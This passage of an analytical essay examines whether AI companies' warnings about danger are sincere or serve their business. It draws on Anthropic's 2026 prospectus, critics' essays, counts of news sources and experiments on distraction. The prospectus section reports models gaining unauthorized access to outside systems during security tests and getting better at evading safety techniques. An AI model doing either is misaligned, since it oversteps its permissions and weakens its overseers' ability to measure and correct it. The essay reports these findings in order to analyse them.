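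The other 38 percent and the 43 percent in the American study measure different things. A company that warned only that rivals might adopt AI faster would count in the American study but not in this one.

Companies that build general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks. The 13 among the largest 100 mentioned an average of 8.1 each, compared with 2.9 for the whole hundred. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment (AI acting against the aims of the people who build or use it). None of the 100 acknowledged the risk that developers race to release AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe. Yet competition over AI features heavily in the American filings, mainly as a race the company might lose, and the large technology firms write about the huge investments they need to stay ahead.

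Neither study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, the firms whose warnings people argue about most, because they had no listed shares when the researchers collected the documents. No one could compare either firm's public and shareholder texts until Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026.

### Anthropic's prospectus beside its public warnings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the company's purpose on its cover page as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to the same page, the seven co-founders will control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the directors. Anyone who buys shares accepts as a legal fact much of what the indispensability frame only suggests.

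Reporters were struck by how much space Anthropic gave to risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages, compared with 38 for the rocket company SpaceX. Length alone is not very informative, since the next longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker.

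The content of Anthropic's S-1 is more unusual. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company warns AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also writes that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

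Few of the big technology companies in the 2025 study wrote so directly about faults in their own products, but the warnings are poor evidence that Anthropic is sincere. A company can be punished under securities law for leaving out a serious risk, so listing too many is usually safer. Anthropic also had little choice after years of public warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and omitting the possibility from the prospectus would have invited lawsuits whether or not he meant the figure.

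Anthropic had more freedom over tone and prominence, and there it gave the danger less weight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had criticized Altman for underplaying danger in "The Gentle Singularity". He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The most prominent quotation on Anthropic's website for investors is about benefits such as faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases.

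Its staff had been blunter the month before. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade but stressed that current models pose little risk. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

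Mowshowitz says the same process is Anthropic's core business plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless its models come to improve their successors. Hubinger and the prospectus appear to predict the same development, but Hubinger presents it as the main danger and the prospectus presents it as a condition of commercial success. A reader of only one of them would get a lopsided picture. Both could still be sincere. A person can consistently believe that a technology is very dangerous and that a company must build it to survive, and Anthropic's critics object to that combination.

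Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) that harms appear in the filing only as possible costs to the company. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing skills. He accepts that this is largely how a prospectus works, and wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. He also points to a line in which Anthropic warns that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which suggests that its lawyers see a legal risk in speaking about danger.

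### What the critics say the firms gain

One charge against the firms is that warning of danger is good for business. In the AI Now Institute's version, people who hear that AI is terrifying conclude it must be powerful. For the charge to be true, audiences have to draw that conclusion, customers or investors have to pay more as a result, and the extra money has to exceed what the firm loses by alarming everyone else. The claim that firms do this deliberately also requires executives to have reasoned this way.

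In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian Merchant quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a summer study in 1956. An earlier, duller proposal had failed. Merchant thinks talk of extinction now serves the firms in a similar way and positions Anthropic and OpenAI for "maximal profit".

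The McCarthy story shows that a dramatic name can raise money, but not that McCarthy doubted the research, to which he devoted his career. If Anthropic's managers thought the prospect of extinction raised its share price, the investor website was the obvious place to mention it, but they led with cures for disease. A critic could answer that investors had already heard the warnings for years, or that enormous capability is what sells and the warnings only help to make that claim believable. The second answer is fairly strong, since self-improving AI is prominent in both the warnings and the business plan.

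The other charge is that describing AI as a dangerous technology that only a few careful companies can handle may lead governments to write rules that those companies can meet but newcomers cannot. This holds only if the warnings produce rules, the rules burden small firms more than large ones, and the large firms want them. The texts cannot show whether regulators have been captured, because that depends on the legislation.

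Nicolas Kayser-Bril thinks instead that the firms wanted to weaken regulation, in particular the European Union's AI Act (*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril, 2026). Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks they tried to do this by drawing attention away from present harms and presenting themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules drawn up by American firms. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the Act.

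His evidence is mostly a sequence of events, and several governments and companies had their own reasons to want a weaker law. The two accounts of what the firms want also conflict, because a company that warns of catastrophe to obtain strict licensing is not doing so to avoid regulation, at least not in the same country at the same time. Critics could reconcile them by saying that the firms want rules they have helped to design and oppose the rest. OpenAI asked Congress for federal rules and opposed California's SB 1047, which fits that reading fairly well but would also fit a sincere preference for national law over state law.

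### Alexander's three replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

He supports the claim about outside experts mainly with Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. He describes most of them as academics with no company affiliation. More than half put at least a 10 percent chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

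Many of these researchers understand the systems as well as the companies' staff do, so it would be odd if firms had fooled them with an invented worry. But by 2024 they had lived through more than a year of corporate warnings, and a critic could say that the survey measures the effect of those warnings. An earlier survey by Grace's group, AI Impacts, is less open to that objection because it ran in mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 738 researchers who answered, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Even allowing for that, the concern was common among researchers before the executives' best-known warnings.

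Alexander's examples vary in quality. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for a decade and whose resignation Alexander himself mentions. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a better example. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried, so running such a company does not reliably lead people to warn about AI.

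People who gave up money are more credible witnesses. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Neither gained from boosting his former employer's reputation. Alexander goes too far when he says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, because he gives no figures comparing the two groups.

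Alexander's evidence of what leaders said earlier is the most persuasive part of his essay, at least for Amodei. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

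People who expressed a belief years before they could profit from it were probably sincere. But that doesn't explain why they repeat it now, or how much they emphasize it. Altman's warnings softened between 2023 and 2025, when "The Gentle Singularity" promised abundance, though nothing suggests that he had stopped believing in the risk. Commercial interest can affect which beliefs executives publicize without changing the beliefs themselves.

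Alexander's history of OpenAI also complicates his case. He quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, but recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander reports that Brockman's side usually prevailed in such disputes. If so, Amodei's sincerity is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaved in those years, because the sincere people were not running the company.

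Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish is the hardest to assess, because firms do foolish things and a strategy can look clever until it fails. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic expects opponents to quote its warnings in court. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of disasters, which suggests that most managers of dangerous products see no profit in advertising the danger. He takes this as proof that the AI firms' strategy is new, but a simpler explanation is that some AI executives believe what they say.

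The message could still help a firm with one audience while hurting it with another. Grace's survey, which Alexander uses as evidence of sincerity, also shows that most AI researchers want more work on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic compete to hire these people, and a company that talks openly about catastrophe and offers them a job preventing it has an advantage over one that does not. Leike and Sutskever's post made that offer, so it may have been bad publicity in general but very good for recruitment.

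None of the three replies addresses Kayser-Bril's considered view. He raises the idea that executives met secretly in 2023, but thinks it more likely that they saw the story was working and pushed ahead with it. Nobody would have had to lie, since believers could have founded the companies, noticed that reporters and politicians responded to warnings, and then issued more of them. Alexander's evidence is strong against a plot but barely counts against this milder account, in which commercial success determines which sincere statements the public hears most often. To test it, a researcher would need to know what the firms considered publishing but left out, probably from internal emails or testimony from former staff.

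### Belief and influence

Much of the argument over motive doesn't help establish whether corporate messages change policy. When von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a 2023 speech, whether Altman and Amodei, who had signed it, believed it made no difference to what she said. Whose judgement she trusted may have mattered a good deal. Kayser-Bril attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it, and the professors Hinton and Bengio also signed it. If the executives persuaded her, the firms influenced European policy even if every executive was sincere, but they may have had little influence on her if she was relying on the professors, however bad the critics suspect the firms' motives were.

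## Content analyses of the news: whom reporters quote

Probably few people outside the industry read company blogs, so most of what AI companies write reaches the public through reporters, if at all. Researchers have studied this step mainly by counting whom reporters quote. In most of these counts, reporters quote people from industry more than any other outside sources. It is harder to tell whether the articles also carry the companies' ideas.

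### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns texts into numbers by applying the same written rules to each one. Researchers choose a sample of articles by outlet, date and search term. They write a codebook, which defines each category and tells the coders (the people who read the articles) what to do in doubtful cases. Several coders then read some of the same articles separately, so the researchers can check whether different coders reach the same answers using the rules.

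For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, for articles published in the two years to November 2022. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents but not for "AI", which also turned up authors' initials. Of the 2,594 articles they found, they kept the 1,588 that offered some interpretation of AI rather than only mentioning it. Eleven coders recorded each interpretation and who offered it.

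Zai and colleagues tested agreement on 110 articles. They used kappa, a score that allows for the agreement coders would reach by guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study used a version that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, or one in eight for its eight types of speaker. Its kappa for speaker type was 0.72, meaning coders agreed about three times in four. That is acceptable for this kind of work, but a gap of a few points between two groups could still come from coders' disagreements.

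The unit of counting can affect the results more than the coders do. If an article quotes Sam Altman six times and a professor once, industry accounts for 86 percent of the quotes and half of the people quoted, while a count of articles with an industry source gives 100 percent. All three figures are correct, but people who cite these studies often confuse them.

Software can code far more articles than people can, but it makes its own errors. When Zai and colleagues used a program to identify the people named in the articles, politicians made up the largest share of voices at 32.8 percent, compared with 3.2 percent in the human coding. Articles usually name politicians by title even when the politicians say nothing, while reporters, who do much of the interpreting, hardly ever name themselves. So an automated count of names is a poor measure of who is speaking, even when it covers many articles.

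### Counts of news from before 2025

The best-known count predates ChatGPT by four years. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets and found that industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles. The products listed in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* include running shoes and sex robots, so many of the companies were not AI developers.

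Brennen, Howard and Nielsen also found that 33 percent of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. The Reuters Institute, which published the study, describes this in its summary as a third of articles, but Nielsen later described it as a third of the unique sources, which is probably right. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior people, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

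A year later, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at the academics in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. They took the 150 most-cited AI scholars with university email addresses in each of Britain and the United States, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each scholar since 1980. Forty-nine of the 300 also had ties to industry. They received 64.8 percent of the news mentions but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. That works out to about nine times as many mentions per scholar as those without industry ties received. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news in connection with AI.

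So some of the "academic" sources in the 2018 study probably worked partly for companies, in which case 33 percent understates industry's share. But Brennen and colleagues point out that researchers' prominence may have led to their company ties rather than the reverse, because companies had been hiring prominent researchers. Some mentions may also date from before the scholar had any ties to a company.

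Zai and colleagues published in 2025, but their sample also belongs to this older period, ending about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 6,841 statements about AI that their coders recorded, reporters themselves made 62.6 percent, businesspeople 13.4 percent and scientists 11.5 percent. Excluding reporters, the business share is about 36 percent and the scientists' share about 31 percent. The business share is close to the British figure from 2018, but the scientists' share is much higher than the British figure for academics.

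*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which mostly studies news about policy, mentions an analysis of 1,000 media articles in which journalists quoted companies by far the most. The 25 most-quoted people and organizations included none from civil society, such as charities and campaign groups. Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden published it in 2023 as "Reframing AI in Civil Society". Tanner founded Rootcause, the organization behind the analysis.

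An announcement for a talk by Tanner, The Maybe's *Insight Session*, mentions thousands of print articles, so the 1,000 may be a subset. It also says 40 percent of print articles were tagged as corporate news or AI trends. That figure is hard to compare with the 60 percent from 2018 because "AI trends" could include almost anything.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Birhane and colleagues report this as 67 percent of quotes and add that 6 percent came from civil society. Barakat counted people, not quotes, and found that civil society made up 3.5 percent of those mentioned, whether quoted or not. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call industry insiders "experts" but described a Berkeley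 professor as an "outside expert".

The 67 percent figure is the highest share in any of these counts and one of the least documented. Barakat's article gives neither the sample size nor the level of agreement between coders. At least one of the stories was about a lawsuit brought by X, Elon Musk's social network, and a reporter covering a company's lawsuit will naturally quote the company. Barakat works for The Maybe, which hosted Tanner's talk and describes its purpose as challenging the power of the technology industry. The two counts are therefore less independent than they look, though this does not make either one wrong.

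### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent count comes from Carma, a company that sells media monitoring to communications departments. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarizes an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43 percent of the leading commentators. Among the heads of AI companies, Altman had 33 percent of the coverage, Musk 27 percent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4 percent. Carma does not explain in the summary how it chose the articles or checked its coding.

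Carma classed 57 percent of the coverage as positive. The tone was more positive around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements than in between. This is consistent with companies driving the news, since they decide when most of those events happen.

Some recent coverage is more critical. Carma reports one change in February 2025, when several stories broke together, including government bans on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the fight between Musk and OpenAI. From then on, it reports, the news treated AI companies less as innovators and more as responsible for the risks. Carma's analysis of the first half of 2026 reports that chief executives became the public face of AI's effects on work. News stories often linked their AI announcements to layoffs, and examined their messages more closely when they seemed to put efficiency above people. Carma gives no figure for how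 common such stories were.

Coverage of AI in health went the other way, at least until the end of 2024. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, collected 21,773 items about language models and health from the news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was mostly positive and grew more so over two years. Discussion of risks was mostly about wrong or poor-quality information. Reporters may have grown more positive about AI in medicine while growing more negative about other uses, such as those linked to layoffs.

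The shares in these studies might suggest that industry's voice doubled between 2018 and 2024. The table shows why that would be a mistake.

| Study | News covered | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months, 2018 | Sources | 33% from industry |
| Brennen and colleagues | British and US outlets, 1980–2019 | Mentions of 300 top academics | 64.8% to those with industry ties |
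| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Statements about AI, leaving out reporters' own | About 36% from business |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% from commercial technology |
| Carma | 500 outlets, 2025 | Leading commentators | 43% chief executives |

Each row measures something different. Carma's figure leaves out businesspeople who are not chief executives, and Barakat's comes from a single newspaper with a strong interest in Silicon Valley. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 study with the same outlets and codebook, which would be the obvious way to test whether industry's share has grown.

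### How much of the danger frame gets into the news

Most of these counts group all industry voices together, whether they promise abundance or warn of catastrophe. The detailed results in Zai and colleagues allow a rough separation for the years before ChatGPT. Of the 916 statements by businesspeople, 21 (about 2 percent) were coded as presenting AI as humanity's downfall or as beyond human control, and 144 as presenting it as a revolutionary breakthrough.

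Reporters wrote in apocalyptic terms about twice as often, in 4 percent of their own statements. The figure was 9 percent for campaigners, ordinary citizens and non-scientific experts. So the fear of AI in those newspapers did not come mainly from companies. However, the sample ends before the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement of 2023, and its "business" category includes every kind of company.

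Researchers disagree about the period since then. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that news about AI follows the rule "if it bleeds, it leads", and that talk of future extinction diverts attention from discrimination and environmental harm today. Nielsen thinks such alarming stories are the exception. He cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 published studies, which found mostly favourable coverage with an economic slant.

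Both could be right, because a few alarming stories can draw a large audience. The Maybe reports that in Tanner's study, most AI videos on YouTube did not touch on social, political or moral matters, but those about global or existential risks had extremely high numbers of plays per video. Counting videos rather than plays would therefore make existential risk look marginal.

Carma found that Anthropic received 4 percent of the coverage of AI companies in 2025, against 22 percent for OpenAI, although Anthropic warns about AI more than most companies do. The gap may be only weak evidence against critics' claim that such warnings are good publicity, because it may mostly reflect how widely people used the products. ChatGPT appeared in 36 percent of all the coverage and Anthropic's Claude in 4 percent. The figures don't show how much coverage Anthropic would have had without the warnings.

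The risks an outlet emphasizes also depend on its politics. In 2018, right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in six countries and finds that right-leaning American outlets still prioritize different AI risks, often in politicized language. If reporters simply passed on what companies sent them, coverage should vary less with an outlet's politics.

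### Why reporters quote companies so often

Zai and colleagues describe the AI debate as driven by events, because no election or referendum sets its timetable. The news site SAN, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, compares AI coverage to "a shockwave after a bomb" because it follows announcements of new models or studies. Companies supply many of these events, and a reporter who writes about a new model can hardly avoid the company that made it.

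Companies also supply text for news stories. Brennen and colleagues interviewed British technology journalists in 2019, and one estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others did it regularly. A tabloid reporter described reworking quotes from other outlets as "basically bridging the line with stealing". If ten outlets reuse a quote from one press release, a researcher records ten industry quotes, even though at most one reporter spoke to the company.

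Newsrooms have less time and expertise than they used to. J. Scott Brennen, who led both British studies, connects the pattern to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. Reporters without a specialist background depend more on official sources, and several he interviewed at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets. For a reporter on deadline, a source who has given a usable quote before is a safe choice. One journalist said that once you find somebody who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long".

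Independent experts have also become scarcer. Another of the journalists complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. This was an exaggeration, but a reporter looking for an expert on the most advanced systems in 2019 would often have found someone on a company's payroll. The problem may be worse now, since companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders can't.

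Access is the explanation with the least evidence. Executives choose whom they talk to, so reporters have some reason not to annoy them. Birhane and colleagues go further and write that journalists help to spread industry narratives "or face exclusion", but the news story they cite is about technology companies building their own friendly media, not cutting off critical reporters. Testing the claim would require comparing the interviews and early briefings reporters got before and after they published something critical. The other explanations are enough to produce a high share of industry quotes even if no company punished a reporter.

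### The same 60 percent in two newsrooms

The 60 percent figure from 2018 does not by itself establish that companies steer the news, though critics tend to read it as a sign that they do. Suppose, for example, that 200 things happen in AI in a month and a newspaper has room for 100 stories.

In the first newsroom, companies are behind 120 of the 200 events, and universities, courts, governments and others are behind the rest. The editors favour neither group and cover half the events in each, so they print 60 stories about companies and 40 about everyone else.

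In the second newsroom, companies are behind only 60 of the events and others are behind 140. Each company event comes with a press release and an executive ready to talk, so the reporters cover all 60 and have room for 40 of the other 140.

Company stories make up 60 percent of both newspapers' coverage, so a content analysis would give identical results for both, but the newspapers differ in the events they left out. The first newsroom gave every event a 50 percent chance of coverage. The second covered every company event and gave any other event a 29 percent chance. More coders or a better codebook would not reveal this difference, because coders only see what the newspapers printed.

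A researcher would need a list of events drawn from sources other than the news, such as court records, journals and companies' release notes. Even then, company events might get more coverage because they matter more. A new model that millions of people will use is a bigger story than most committee reports. Companies also stage some events to get coverage, so the 120 events in the first newsroom may already reflect some company influence.

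Brennen and colleagues started from 300 scholars, including many whom reporters had ignored, and used academic citations as a rough measure of importance. Scholars with industry ties got far more coverage than their citations would predict, which suggests that reporters favored industry sources. But citations do not measure news value very well. A moderately cited researcher at DeepMind may have worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, which would have given reporters good reason to call.

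### What a share of quotes leaves out

A reporter can quote an executive without accepting the executive's frame. The 2026 coverage that Carma describes features many chief executives, and much of it uses their own announcements against them. A source count would score an article about layoffs as half industry if it quoted the chief executive once and a laid-off worker once, regardless of how readers interpreted it.

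Reporters can also adopt a company's frame without quoting anyone. Zai and colleagues sorted many of the statements by whether they favoured AI. When businesspeople talked about practical progress, 83 percent of their statements were favourable. Reporters writing in their own voice were nearly as positive, at 79 percent, compared with 65 percent for campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts. Since reporters made almost two-thirds of all the statements, a study that counts only quotes misses most of the interpretation. Reporters may have got their optimism from companies, or they may have formed the same view from the same products. They also produce their own frames, such as the battle among tech giants that Bareis found in the New York Times.

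None of these counts traces a particular phrase from a company's blog into the news. Altman's "a few thousand days" would be easy to trace because it is distinctive and has a date. A source count would record Altman as one industry source in the Fortune story about his essay, but it would miss a columnist who used his timetable a month later without naming him. The column would probably be better evidence of influence, because its writer would be taking the claim for granted.

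Some researchers have begun to study frames in the news directly, on a scale too large for human coders. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to group millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and interviewed 57 AI professionals about the results. One of the main debates they identify is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which is close to what the companies argue about in their essays. However, they aimed to map how people make sense of AI, not to find out who used a frame first.

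## Experiments and polls on what audiences come to believe

A newspaper can carry an AI company's message without changing its readers' opinions. Critics of the danger frame worry in particular that talk of human extinction draws readers' concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Political scientists have tested part of this distraction argument on more than 10,000 people.

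### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of their sources is a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which said that doomsday talk feeds a race between countries and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Another is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who regards the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Their reconstruction has two premises and a conclusion:

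1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

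Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. They answer the claim about politicians with the example of California governor Gavin Newsom, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic risks.

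Uuk and his co-authors conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. The veto is a weaker example than it looks, because legislators had already spent months on the bill that they could have spent on something else. Uuk is not a neutral party, since he also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. The strongest part of the paper is the objection to the second premise, which treats concern as a fixed quantity, so that more of it for one danger means less for another. The co-authors see no reason to assume this.

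In September 2026, days after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down, Lennard (2026) published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She described talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and says her point holds whatever the executives believe. Her evidence is that the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against AI's present harms, and she points to classroom bans on AI and mass opposition to data centres.

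If the warnings had worked as Lennard suspects, people should soon have cared less about present harms. Less than a month later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Data centres had also become prominent in the midterm election campaigns. Concern about present harms was therefore high after the warnings, though a single poll cannot show how high it would have been without them.

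### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and balanced each sample by gender and political leaning. Nobody took part twice.

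Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times.

Everyone then rated several harms. In the first experiment, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this wording might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they asked all three questions.

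The researchers registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. The table gives the change among people who read the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
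| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As one would expect, the extinction headlines strengthened beliefs about extinction, but only slightly. The rise was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6 percent of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about half as large in proportion, and it was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

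If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the rows on those harms would show negative numbers, and one does. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which fell just short of the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The June experiment deserves more weight because it had more people and each of them rated every statement, while each person in May rated only one statement of each kind. It found a rise of 0.11 points. Based on the unadjusted P value of 0.45, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The headlines probably caused no large distraction, but a very small one remains possible.

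The article's title goes further than the data. Hoes stays closer to them in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. It is hard to dispute the other main result, that people in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and that the extinction headlines did not reverse that order.

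### What one sitting leaves out

An experiment like this can show that headlines caused a change, which a poll can't. But Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions right after participants read the headlines, so the study can't show whether the effect would have disappeared within a week or grown if participants had read similar headlines every day for three years.

The control group had also heard the warnings before. By February 2024, anyone who followed the news had seen a year of ChatGPT stories and the extinction statement signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those had already persuaded most of the people they ever would, five more headlines would add little, and the experiment would understate the effect of the whole campaign. But Prolific pays people to read, while most people scroll past most headlines, so the experiment would overstate the effect of any one headline.

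Ratings also fail to capture competition for space, because a participant can give every harm nine out of ten while a newspaper has only so many pages. If a newspaper prints five articles on extinction and drops five on police use of facial recognition, its readers may end up less worried about facial recognition because they read less about it, even though no extinction article lowered their concern. An experiment that adds headlines cannot reproduce that loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the tendency to treat AI systems as human, makes a similar distinction. Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but it leaves open what happens to funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. None of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list is about individual readers.

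Longer and more personal persuasion may change people's views more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which asked about existential risk from AI before and after the event. Attending a talk is more like hearing an executive's long podcast interview than reading a headline. But the audience had chosen to attend, so even a large change in their views would be weak evidence about people who would never have come.

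### Message tests by campaigners

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction grips people less than other topics do, contrary to what the distraction argument assumes. They work for campaign and advocacy organizations, take the existential risk seriously and want the public to press for AI rules, so they had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

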